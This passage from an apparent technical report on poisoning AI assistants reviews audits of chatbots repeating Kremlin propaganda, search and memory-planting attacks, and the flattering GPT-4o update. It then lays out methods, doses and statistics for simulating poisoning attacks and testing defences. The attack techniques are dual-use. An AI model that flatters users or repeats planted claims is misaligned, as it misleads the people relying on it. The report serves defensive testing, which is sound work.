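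*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the Moscow-based network, using three styles of prompt, which produced 450 answers (Daly describes the method in UNITED24 Media). The chatbots repeated the false story in about a third of the answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no clear verdict in the rest.

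*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate. The researchers gave 13 prompts to four chatbots, several times each, from Britain and Switzerland, and only 21 of the 416 answers supported a false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim but flagged it as disinformation.

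Three audits followed in 2026. In one, the British think tank Demos took 50 narratives from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet that poses as a human rights group (Euronews, 2026). Miller, who co-wrote the Demos report, writes in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of answers went along with the outlet's claims. Another 31% used the claims without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

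The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large only on topics that pro-Kremlin sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. The largest audit, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), generated questions automatically from both propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

| Audit | Basis of the questions | Answers | What counted | Share |
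|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 450 | Repeating the story | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts on known false claims | 416 | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Demos | 50 narratives from one outlet | 3,000 | Supporting or amplifying the claim | 17% |
| Global Disinformation Index | Topics with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70–71% |
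| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions from propaganda and news | Nearly 90,000 | Agreeing with a propaganda narrative | Under 10% |

Much of this range comes from differences in which questions were asked and what counted as a bad answer. In the Global Disinformation Index audit, among answers that repeated the claim, Claude flagged or contradicted it in 60% and presented it as true in 28%. The figures for Mistral were 20% and 48%. Answers that presented the claim as true therefore made up about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of Mistral's, well below the headline 70%.

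Greene and Shapiro's results are a better guide to what an ordinary user will see. The rate they measured stayed below 10% even for questions built from propaganda, and was lower still for normal questions about Ukraine. They found no model that was best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin domains, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin perspectives, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with them.

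### Deliberate seeding or a lack of other sources

NewsGuard attributes its result to deliberate seeding, in which the network floods the web so that chatbots will pick up its claims. There is decent evidence of this intention. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI". The newsletter International Intrigue cites a Bloomberg report on leaked documents from a Kremlin-linked unit, which describe 200,000 German web pages designed to influence AI systems. But the intention, even with a large budget behind it, doesn't show that the pages changed any chatbot's answers.

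Alyukov and colleagues attribute Pravda links to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. The links appeared in 34 of the 416 answers they examined, all in response to narrow prompts. Of these, 14 came from prompts on NewsGuard's list and 20 from prompts written to match claims found only in Pravda stories. Prompts about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers argue that if seeding had worked, the links would have appeared across all kinds of prompt.

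That argument is stronger against poisoned training than against poisoned search results. An attacker who relies on search has reason to choose topics with no competition, because genuine documents push planted ones out of the top results, as they did in the RAG Security Bench. We would therefore expect the links to appear only in data voids whether an attacker had seeded them successfully or they had surfaced by accident because there were few other sources.

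An attacker can also create the void by inventing an event, because the attacker will be the only source on it, at least for a while. The Global Disinformation Index asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. Mainstream outlets had not covered the village's capture because, according to the audit, Russia had not captured it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial, so the two explanations are closer than they appear in the dispute.

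They are right, however, that NewsGuard did not show that the network's huge output caused the answers. Lawfare, a legal and security site, reports that NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, found a rate of 31.75% for a different Russian operation. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it could also mean that the rate depends more on how NewsGuard asks its questions than on how much a particular network publishes. The flyingpenguin blog post *Haversack of RAG* similarly complains that Demos's leading questions showed that chatbots often go along with such questions, but not that anyone had manipulated the sources. Asking the same questions before and after a network publishes a claim would give more convincing evidence.

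Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough either. The Global Disinformation Index gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for only one with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other). One possible reason is that the same claims were available on unlisted sites, though the sample is too small to rule out a benefit from blocking.

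### Training or search

When a chatbot that can search the web gives a false answer, it is rarely possible to tell from the answer whether the error came from its training or from a page it had just read. A link to a Pravda site shows that the chatbot searched, but a missing link is only weak evidence that it didn't, because Claude Sonnet 5 searched in two ways during the Global Disinformation Index audit and only one of them produced citations. Counting links is also a poor way to identify which chatbots are misled. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, nearly all the Pravda links came from Microsoft's Copilot, but Google's Gemini supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers.

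Pravda articles may well be in some training sets too. The network's links appear in Wikipedia articles, and Riddle Russia reports that the French agency Viginum found people inserting them systematically. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a multilingual open model removed the network's domains from their training data. They know of no earlier model with state propaganda filtered out in this way. None of this evidence measures how the articles affected any model.

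How quickly a chatbot repeats planted content sometimes shows whether it came from training data or a live search. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a page on his own website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a championship that does not exist. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how both chatbots then repeated the claim to anyone who asked. The claim spread within about 24 hours, much too fast for either company to have trained a new model on the page, so the chatbots must have found it by searching. Schneier (2026) discusses the test in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a title that wrongly suggests the claim entered through training.

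Germain's topic was ideal for the attack. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that search data showed no interest in hot-dog-eating journalists, so one page could easily dominate the results. Later that month, a reader of Schneier's blog asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, the same question. Grok still called Germain the reigning champion, but it also explained that the page was a deliberate fake. By then, news stories about the test were available too. This is only one answer, but it fits the results of the RAG Security Bench.

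The test is therefore weak evidence about well-documented facts, such as a warranty that appears on the manufacturer's own site and in dozens of shops. Product recommendations are easier to influence. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a study of requests for the best product or service of some kind. In roughly 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a blog post in which a company had ranked itself first. Publishing such a list falls between ordinary marketing and poisoning, and a filter for false statements would have trouble catching it because "best" is partly a matter of opinion.

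### Recommendations planted in assistants' memories

Some companies have tried to plant recommendations in an AI assistant's memory. Microsoft (2026) found them doing this through website buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". The button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this as a preference, it may favour the company in later chats.

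Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and law. All were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and one sold security products. Free software for adding such buttons had made the method easy to copy, and its promoters described it as a way to get more citations from AI systems.

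These figures count attempts. Microsoft does not say how many people clicked, how often an assistant saved the instruction, or how often a saved instruction changed a recommendation. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and several attacks that had worked earlier no longer did. The search covered only links that appeared in emails, so it could have missed website buttons whose links were never emailed.

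The evidence that the method works is therefore much weaker than the evidence that people use it. Unlike the laboratory attack MINJA, it does not require customers to share a memory, because the visitor triggers it in her own account. She can delete the saved note if she thinks to look for it. Microsoft also recommends that companies search their email and chat logs for links that open an assistant with words such as "remember" or "trusted source" already filled in.

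### Campaigns by opponents of AI

Some people poison data openly, as a protest. Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted text. Futurism reports that the project aims to make AI models malfunction and that, according to an anonymous source, its members work for major American AI companies. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* says the project was inspired by research published in October 2025, which found that a few malicious documents can be enough to poison a model.

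Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the project's effect on a trained model. The first of the three conditions for inclusion is easy to meet because the website owners are willing participants. The other two are harder because the source of the text is public, so a developer can block its addresses or collect samples and train a filter on them. Copies on other sites would be more difficult to catch.

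The research that inspired the campaign also supports it less than its organisers seem to think. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents all taught the same response to the same trigger. If the errors in corrupted text vary from page to page, they do not train the model toward any one behaviour, and there is no reason to expect a few hundred such pages to lower its general quality.

A Reddit community devoted to poisoning AI systems had 46,000 followers by August 2026, seven months after it started. Gray (2026), in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, reports that such groups write false stories styled as personal experience, which AI companies value as training data. Their best-known success was an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo stating that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Because the summary came from a search service, it is better evidence that false posts can reach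 search results than that they have changed a model's training, and the community's follower count is not evidence of either.

### When feedback changed a live service

The standard example of users corrupting a live chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because it had started posting offensive messages following contact with hostile users. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) treats this as a case of data poisoning. That may be right, but the posts alone don't show whether Tay had learned from those users, which would have affected its replies to other people, or was simply responding to what they had just written.

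A 2025 case shows the role of training more clearly, though it involved no attacker. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it believed this and other changes had together weakened the reward signal that had kept flattery in check.

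Honest users' ratings were enough to cause the problem, because many people like being agreed with and their ratings pushed the model toward agreeing with them. OpenAI did not test specifically for flattery before release, so the update went ahead with good overall results. The dishwasher company's customers could likewise make its assistant worse through their ratings, even if no rival interferes. The case doesn't show how many false ratings an attacker would need, because the effect came from the ordinary feedback of a very large number of users.

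## Ways to simulate a poisoning attack and how to measure the outcome

A simulation can show how much poison caused a failure and what the system would have done without any, because the tester chooses the amount and keeps a clean control. An incident on a live service rarely shows either. The dishwasher company could simulate an attack in seven main ways, which differ in cost and in how much of a real attack they include.

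| Method | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | Cost | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a poisoned model and a clean control from scratch | Learning the poison along with everything else | Getting poison into the data, and often the size of a commercial model | Very high | Understates triggered behaviour if the models are small |
| Resuming from a saved checkpoint | A short stretch of training | Most of the clean training that would follow | Moderate | Overstates how much poison survives |
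| Training a series of small models and extrapolating | The trend with size or dose | The large model itself | High | Can go either way |
| Inserting documents into a copy of the index | Retrieval, reranking and the answer | Getting documents into the real index | Low | Overstates |
| Placing documents straight into the model's context | The answer | Retrieval and reranking | Very low | Usually overstates |
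| Replaying a stored crawl with substituted text | Text extraction and filtering | Moderators, and the effect on a model | Moderate | Overstates inclusion |
| Simulating users who rate or converse | Prompts, votes or chats, and what the system learns from them | Account limits and other users' reactions | Moderate | Overstates |

Few companies can afford to train models from scratch. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models for their main experiment. The largest model that Graf and colleagues used had only 1.3 billion parameters, yet one run took about nine hours on four servers of H100 graphics processors. Commercial models are far larger. Tests on small models can also underestimate the risk. When Hu and colleagues planted a command in command-line agents, its success rate over 32 attempts rose from 13.1% in the smallest agent to 92.7% in the largest.

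Cost also affects which behaviours researchers test. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful request with or without a trigger, because it has not yet learned to refuse. Researchers who plant a backdoor for harmful answers therefore have to pay for post-training before they can measure its effect. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German replies partly because they could measure them during pretraining. Their main results leave out post-training, so the results may overstate the effect that would reach a product's users.

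Resuming from a checkpoint takes much less compute than training from scratch. Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia from its halfway point for up to 300 updates, about 0.2% of the 143,000 in its full training. They also restored the saved state of the optimiser, the part of the training software that sets the size of each update, to keep the resumed run close to the original. As in the runs from scratch, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned samples, which supports using resumed runs as a substitute. But testing straight after the poisoned updates doesn't capture the effect of later clean training, which slowly weakened the backdoor.

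Extrapolating from small models to large ones is risky. Halder and colleagues found that the relationship between dose and damage changed with model size and length of training, so a curve fitted to small, briefly trained models may not hold for a large one. In Graf and colleagues' brand-preference results, for example, the shift after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 0.9 in the second largest. A straight line fitted to the shifts in the four smaller models against the logarithm of model size predicts no effect in the largest, where the measured shift was 2.6 points. That shift may be noise, but the forecast would not have justified ruling out an effect.

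For a retrieval pipeline, testing on a copy of the index usually gives the most useful results for the effort. Zou and colleagues used this method in *PoisonedRAG* and reported attack success rates of 88% to 99% with the poison already in the index. The copy should contain all the company's genuine documents, because they compete with the planted ones. It should also split documents exactly as the real system does. Otherwise, the test will overstate the success of attacks that chunk boundaries would weaken, as they did in the *Confundo* tests by Hu and colleagues.

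*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a test skips retrieval. It used seven attacks that add text to a product description to make a shopping assistant recommend the product. These attacks are mostly prompt injection, but the altered text has to pass through the same stages as a false fact. One version of the test swapped the altered description into a list that the retriever had already returned, while the other re-indexed the collection and searched again.

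Re-indexing lowered the average attack success rate from 30% to 23%. The rate for a fixed block of instructions fell from 44% to 15%, largely because the block made the description a poorer match for the customer's query. The rate for one attack rose from 50% to 54% because its text repeated the query and so ranked higher. Skipping the reranker can understate the risk. Success was 16.5 points higher on average when a reranker reordered the same ten documents and passed them all on.

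Replaying a crawl requires no model training. Graf and colleagues used this method to estimate inclusion at 0.13%, which is probably too high for a randomly chosen page because no moderator or spam filter screened the comments.

Simulated users have a similar weakness. In *LLM Hypnosis*, 200 poisoned ratings changed a small model's choices, but the simulation included no account limits and no ratings from honest customers who disagreed.

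### Random errors and planned attacks

A company might instead corrupt some of its data at random and see whether the answers get worse, but the resulting score can hide the harm a targeted attack would do. Suppose it corrupts 20 of its 2,000 wiki pages, and each of 100 test questions depends on a different page. On average, one answer will be wrong, for a score of 99%. A rival who edits only the warranty page also makes one answer wrong, so the score is the same. But the rival has chosen the error that costs the company most, and every customer who asks about the warranty gets the wrong answer.

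Random errors also rarely match. A rival's five pages would all give a one-year warranty, but five randomly damaged pages might give five different terms, and a model may then detect the conflict or use a sixth page that is correct.

The drop in accuracy also depends on the kind of error injected. In *RAGSTRESS*, by Yang and colleagues, irrelevant filler lowered accuracy by at most 5 points, averaged over three levels of severity, while wrong answers and contradictions lowered it by 10 to 71 points. A company that tested only with filler would have approved every model in the study. *RAGSTRESS* leaves targeted attacks to future work.

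Passing a test with random errors is useful evidence that a system can handle ordinary data quality problems, but weak evidence that it can withstand an attack. Failing is more informative, because a system that cannot cope with accidental errors is unlikely to cope with carefully chosen ones.

### Several doses, including zero

Testing with a single dose of poison can easily mislead. The table shows how often two of Graf and colleagues' models favoured the attacker's company before SFT. The second column gives the score without poison, and the others show the change from that score.

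| Parameters | No poison | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | +3.0 points | +9.5 points | +18.6 points |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | +11.2 points | +18.7 points | +19.0 points |

At a poisoning rate of 0.001%, the larger model shifted almost four times as far as the smaller one, partly because the same rate meant it was trained on 20 times as much poisoned data. The two models looked equally vulnerable at 0.1%, the highest rate tested, because the effect in the larger model had nearly stopped growing by 0.01%.

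It is also important to measure the clean model, which serves as the zero dose. In the smaller model, a tester who assumed that the clean model favoured each company equally would attribute an 8.3-point increase to the lowest dose. The actual increase was 3.0 points, because the clean model already leaned towards the attacker's company.

The gaps between doses limit how precisely a tester can locate a threshold. In one fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues used 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 180 poisoned examples, which locates the threshold to within about ten examples. Their pretraining doses were much further apart, so the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 250 documents. A sensible plan is to start with widely spaced doses, then add more where the result changes.

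For retrieval, the dose is usually the number of planted documents per question, and testing with only one can make a detector look much better than it is. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retrieval scores. With one planted passage per question, two detectors caught 59 of the 60 answers that contained the attacker's claim. With five, they caught none of 96, presumably because the planted passages filled the results and their scores no longer stood out from one another.

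Moderately obvious poison can do more harm than either subtle or obvious poison. In *RAGSTRESS*, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 55.7% of questions correctly when the articles contained subtle contradictions, 41.1% with moderate ones and 56.1% with obvious ones. A language model assigned these severity levels, so the exact pattern may not carry over, but testing only the two extremes would have missed the worst result.

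When each dose requires a new training run, the tester should also repeat runs with different random seeds. Results for Hu and colleagues' middle-sized agent ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% over three runs at the same dose.

### Comparing each request with its clean control

Suppose the company asks its clean and poisoned assistants the same 100 warranty questions. The clean one gives the false term twice, and the poisoned one gives it 31 times.

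| | False answer from the poisoned assistant | Other answer from the poisoned assistant |
|---|---|---|
| False answer from the clean assistant | 1 | 1 |
| Other answer from the clean assistant | 30 | 68 |

The poison turned 30 answers false, and one answer changed the other way. The effect is therefore 29 points, not 31. With b changes towards the false answer, c changes away from it and n questions,

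standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here that is √(31 − 8.41) / 100, or about 4.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 20 to 38 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give almost the same interval in this case. Pairing mainly helps the tester find and examine the questions whose results changed.

Clean errors can be much more common than this. On HotpotQA, Dahal and Xiong found the attacker's answer in 17 of 100 clean runs and in 60 of 100 runs with one planted passage per question, a net increase of 43 points. In 46 of those 60 cases, the answer had not appeared in the clean run, so three questions that had produced it in the clean runs must have stopped doing so with the planted passage. When Dahal and Xiong removed the planted passages and ran the model again, the attacker's answer disappeared in 45 of the 46 new cases,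 which is good evidence that the poison had caused them.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Dahal and Xiong's questions shared planted passages in groups of ten, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole groups instead of single questions. Likewise, the company learns less from ten rewordings of one warranty question than from ten questions about different facts.

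The control model has to go through the same training as the poisoned model, without the poison, because ordinary fine-tuning can lower scores by itself. Souly and colleagues tested one of their poisoned Llama models on easy science questions. It scored 75%, compared with 95% for the original model and only 50% for a model fine-tuned in the same way without poison. Comparing the poisoned model only with the original is therefore misleading, because it makes the drop look like damage from the poison.

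Retrieval makes a matched control easier to build. In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang and colleagues kept clean and corrupted articles in one index, labelled each one, and used a filter at search time to control which kind the retriever could return. The index and the retriever's settings stayed the same in every condition, so only the available articles differed.

### Testing a defence and scoring the answers

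Testing a defence requires four runs per question, using clean and poisoned documents, each with and without the defence. Dahal and Xiong did this with versions of published defences adapted to a common pipeline. With one planted passage per question on HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 responses but added it to 20 others, so the total stayed at 60 of 100 responses. Counting only the removals would have made the defence appear to stop a third of the attacks.

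Those totals came from searching each response for the attacker's answer, which also counts responses that mention the claim in order to reject it. When the researchers read the 40 changed cases, they confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 additions. A language model used as a judge classified 35 responses as endorsing the attacker's answer when no defence was in use and 11 with TrustRAG, which suggests that the defence worked fairly well, although the text search had made it seem useless.

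A simpler defence also looked worse under the judge's scoring. Telling the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of endorsements from 35 to 61. A company could easily add such an instruction and assume that it helped.

The judge agreed with human readers on only 64 of 95 responses, mainly because it marked many as uncertain. When it gave a definite verdict, it agreed on 64 of 69. On 200 clean HotpotQA questions, it marked 147 of TrustRAG's answers as uncertain, so it is unclear how much the defence reduces usefulness. The company should report uncertain verdicts separately and have someone read a sample, especially of the answers that changed.

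### No successes, and many attempts

An attack that never works in testing may still work sometimes. If its true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an attack never succeeds in 100 trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 trials without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

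Small rates matter when an attacker can try repeatedly. The chance of at least one success in m independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 32 attempts succeeds about 27% of the time. At 3%, this rises to about 62%. The company could therefore see no successes in 100 trials and still face an attack that usually works within 32 attempts.

Real attempts may not be independent. Suppose one question in 100 always produces the false answer and the other 99 never do. The average rate is again 1%, but repeating each question 32 times produces the false answer for only one question in 100. Hu and colleagues' rare-string trigger showed some of this clustering. To measure it, a tester should sample several outputs for each of many questions and report both the success rate per output and the share of questions with at least one success.

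The harm determines which figure matters more. Each false warranty answer misleads one customer, so the rate per output is a fair guide. When an agent could install an attacker's program, a single installation is enough to cause the harm, so the chance of at least one matters more.

### Tracing a result to a component

A low attack success rate (ASR) does not show which component stopped the attack. Yin and colleagues recorded how often the altered description reached the retriever's top ten, how often it was among the five documents the reranker passed to the model, and how often the assistant recommended the product. These are their results for four attacks with the BM25 retriever.

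| Attack | In the retriever's top ten | Passed to the model | Product recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions (IOA) | 50.5% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| Text that a language model refined (TAP) | 89.5% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Text that a language model refined (CORE-reason) | 91.0% | 62.5% | 48.0% |
| Computed strings of tokens (SRP) | 74.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% |

TAP's text nearly always worked once the model received it. The reranker provided most of the protection, and the company could lose some of it by passing more of the reranked documents to the model. In a separate test with a fixed list, TAP's success rate was 17 percentage points higher when the model received all ten reranked documents instead of five.

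Only 6 of the 200 altered descriptions reached the model, and two of those succeeded, so SRP's 1% success rate is almost no evidence of whether the model resists this kind of text. The tester could learn more by placing the text directly in the model's context, which is a poor measure of the whole attack but a good way to examine its last stage.

Removing planted passages one at a time shows how many the attacker needs. In Dahal and Xiong's test on HotpotQA, with five planted passages per question, 96 responses contained the attacker's answer. In every case, at least one of the passages was enough by itself, so limiting each outsider to a single page would not have stopped these attacks.

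A tester can replay a crawl to measure how much poisoned text gets into the training data, and do a training run to measure the text's effect on the model. The two results can be multiplied only if both tests use the same kind of text, so Graf and colleagues' results for short comments can't be combined with Souly and colleagues' results for long documents.

Researchers use the term "attack success rate" for different stages. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) defines it as the share of questions for which the retriever returns at least one poisoned document. This measures exposure to poisoned documents, so it cannot be compared directly with a rate of false answers.

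### Existing test tools

VexRAG is a Python package that writes poisoned passages into a retrieval index and checks whether the system still answers correctly. It works with several common types of index and can generate its own test cases. The May 2026 version offers two published attacks, PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG, so passing is weak evidence that a system would withstand an adaptive attack. The project page mentions neither a clean control nor separate rates for retrieval and output. The package is at an early stage, and its developers warn that any release before version 1.0 may break existing configurations.

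Promptfoo's *RAG Poisoning* describes a tool that makes poisoned copies of a company's documents. The user adds them to the index, lists the outcomes that would count as a successful attack and runs a scan. Most of the example attacks contain instructions to the model, so they test prompt injection more than whether the model accepts a false claim. The user can also put the documents straight into the prompt, which skips retrieval. The page doesn't describe a control run without poisoned documents or a separate measure of retrieval.

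Dahal and Xiong have released a package that applies their four-run comparison to a chosen defence. It records every question and prepares answers for a person or a language model to score again. The package covers much of what the other two tools leave out, but it does not estimate whether an attacker could get a document into the index.

All three tools are for retrieval. A company that trains on ratings or web text would have to build most of its own test.

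### Testing without causing harm

The company should never run these tests on the index that serves its customers. VexRAG removes its poisoned passages by default, but its developers warn that an interrupted scan can leave some behind. They advise against testing production or shared indexes and recommend backing up the index first. Working on a separate copy and deleting it afterwards is safer. If the company has to keep the copy, it can label every planted document in advance, as Yang and colleagues did. After the test, it can search for the labels and repeat the clean questions to check that nothing remains.

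Poison can also leave the test copy through other components. If the test assistant shares a memory store with the real one, it may save a false warranty term that the real assistant then repeats to a customer. Test chats and ratings could end up in the next round of fine-tuning. The copy therefore needs its own memory, logs and feedback store.

Harmless payloads, such as Souly and colleagues' gibberish and German replies, limit the damage if something escapes. To test an agent, the company can check the agent's output for a planted command without running the command, and use one that would do nothing if it ran. A false claim about an invented dishwasher is also fairly safe, but it may be easier to plant than a false claim about a real one because no genuine page contradicts it, so the company should include some real products in the isolated copy.

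Promptfoo sends the full text of each document it is given to a remote service, along with the user's email address. It has no local alternative, so the command stops with an error if the remote service is switched off. A company with confidential documents should therefore test with made-up ones that resemble them.

The company should not plant anything on live websites either. Graf et al. and Carlini et al. both studied web poisoning without planting anything on other people's sites. Even a page on the tester's own site can mislead strangers, as Germain's hot-dog page did. A false page about a real warranty could mislead customers, and taking it down would not remove the copies that crawlers had already saved.

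## How the test changes when a component learns from web data or from users

A test on a copy of the assistant covers only the data in that copy. One careful test may be enough if the data stay the same, but the dishwasher company's search results change every day, customers keep rating replies, and the assistant keeps saving notes. A good result can therefore go out of date even if nobody at the company changes a setting.

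| | Fixed, curated dataset | Crawled or live web data | Ratings and conversations | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's unit of effort | A document | A page or domain | An account | A conversation |
| What the attacker can observe | The finished model's answers, and sometimes the dataset | Search rankings and answers, but nothing about training data until a new model comes out | Every reply, before and after each update | Replies in later chats |
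| Delay before an effect | Until the next training run | About a day through search, months through pretraining | Until the next update | Until the next chat that uses the note |
| Reaches other users | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if customers share a store |
| How to undo it | Delete the documents and retrain | Block the page, or replace the base model if it trained on the page | Delete the ratings and retrain from an earlier version | Delete the note and everything that came from it |
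| When to repeat the test | When the dataset changes | When the index or base model changes, plus daily spot checks | Before every update | When the memory rules change, plus monthly samples |

A fixed dataset might be 5,000 model replies that the company's staff wrote. The company can store them, record a hash and test them once. But the content at a list of web addresses can change even if the list never does, because someone can buy an expired domain and replace what is there.

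Testers should report doses in units of attacker effort that the company can limit, such as accounts, as well as in documents or tokens. Suppose 200 poisoned votes are enough for an attack to succeed. The company can't decide how many votes to accept from each customer from that number alone. But if it counts at most ten votes per account, the attacker needs 20 accounts, and the company can assess how hard it is to open that many.

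An attacker gets the fastest feedback from memory, because a claim planted in one chat may turn up in the next. The retrieval tests also work for memory, except that the tester needs two chats, one to plant the claim and one to ask about it.

Suppose the company refreshes its index every night and retrains on ratings every month. A single test before launch would cover the first of the year's 365 indexes and none of its 12 retrained models. Before launch is still the right time to test the base model, but most of the data an attacker could poison arrives later.

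### Web data

An attacker who posts on the web doesn't know how much of the text will reach a training set. Graf and colleagues estimate an inclusion rate of 0.13%, so posting one comment on each of 10,000 randomly chosen pages would put 13 into the training set on average. The number would usually be between 6 and 20 if each comment were included or excluded independently, but one blocklist can remove every comment on a site, so the range is probably wider. The tester should try several doses, including some well above the average.

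An attacker may also be able to test poisoned content against a developer's filters before posting it. Some developers publish their filtering software, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker can run it. A simulated attacker should have the same tools.

Web pages can change between checks. Suppose a rival puts a false warranty page online for two days. If the company checks its search results once a week, the check has a 2/7 (29%) chance of falling within those two days. A daily check would catch the page if the company's searches return the same results as its customers' searches. A rival can also publish an accurate page, wait until it ranks well and then change the warranty term, so the company should approve a page's current text, not its address. The company should also save the text of every page the assistant reads, because the page may have changed by the time a customer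 complains.

Testers rarely control the source of the data. They can't plant false pages on other people's sites, so they have to insert them into saved search results or a stored crawl. Their company didn't collect the base model's training data either, and may not be able to find out what the supplier's crawler retrieved. Graf and colleagues point out that many sites keep crawlers out with access rules, limits on requests or legal agreements. A tester who picks pages in an ordinary browser may therefore choose some that no crawler would collect.

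A web attacker may target a subject without knowing what customers will ask about it, so the tester has to look at results across many questions. Testers have little existing work to borrow from. Xu and colleagues count 42 papers on attacks that poison the source, but only four on defences that mainly protect it.

### Ratings and conversations

Someone who attacks through ratings sees every reply and can adjust the next request. In *LLM Hypnosis*, where the attacker asks the model to pick a true or false sentence at random, Hillel and colleagues aim for requests that make both about equally likely. A rough calculation shows why. If the model writes the false sentence with probability p, the attacker can upvote it in a share p of attempts, and each upvote pushes the model by about 1 − p. Therefore

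expected push per request ≈ p × (1 − p)

This is about 0.05 when p is 5% and 0.25 when p is 50%. An attacker who sees the false sentence in one reply out of 20 can reword the request until the sentence appears in half of them, and then gets about five times as much from each attempt.

A test with a fixed list of prompts leaves out attackers who adapt. The simulated attacker should be able to read the replies and reword its requests, up to a set number of attempts. Blocking identical prompts would not hinder it much, since Hillel and colleagues found that mixing several wordings worked at least as well as using one.

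Each update also changes the replies that customers rate next. Suppose the assistant gives a false warranty term in 2% of answers at launch, and an attacker's votes raise the odds of a false answer by half at every update.

| Updates since launch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.4% | 6.4% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 18.9% |

If the company blocks an update only when false answers rise by more than 5 points over the previous version, it will approve the first five updates. Comparing each version with the launch version instead would block the fourth. In practice, false answers may not increase this steadily, because honest customers may vote the other way. But as the false answer becomes more common, those customers see the true one less often and have fewer chances to upvote it.

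Retraining on data collected during use predates chatbots. NIST describes software that detects attacks on industrial plants and often retrains on data from the plant's operation to keep up with gradual changes. An attacker can imitate the signals of faulty sensors during retraining so that the detector later accepts a real attack as normal.

Defenses against coordinated votes can harm honest customers who happen to agree. If a machine has a faulty pump, its owners may all complain in the same week, in similar words and from new accounts. NIST notes that methods for cleaning training data rely on poisoned examples usually looking different from ordinary ones, but a minority's examples can look different too. One such method removes any example that lowers the model's accuracy. If the accuracy test has few questions about that machine, this method might also remove the owners' ratings.

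An overall false-positive rate can hide this. Suppose 10,000 customers leave ratings, of whom 50 work for a rival and 200 own the faulty machine. A filter flags 45 of the attackers, 40 of the owners and 1% of everyone else. Its overall false-positive rate is only 1.4% (about 138 of 9,950 honest customers), but it has flagged 20% of the owners, who are the people who know about the fault. The company should measure false positives for each group separately. It could also ask customers for their machine's serial number, which separates real owners from invented accounts better than voting patterns do.

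### A test plan for the support assistant

The limits in the plan below might suit the dishwasher company. Another company would need different ones, especially if wrong answers could injure somebody.

| Component | Threat assumed | Simulation | Doses | Clean control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | A backdoor from the supplier's web data | Plant a harmless backdoor in copies of the model, then try to detect it | 50 and 250 training examples | Copies fine-tuned on harmless examples |
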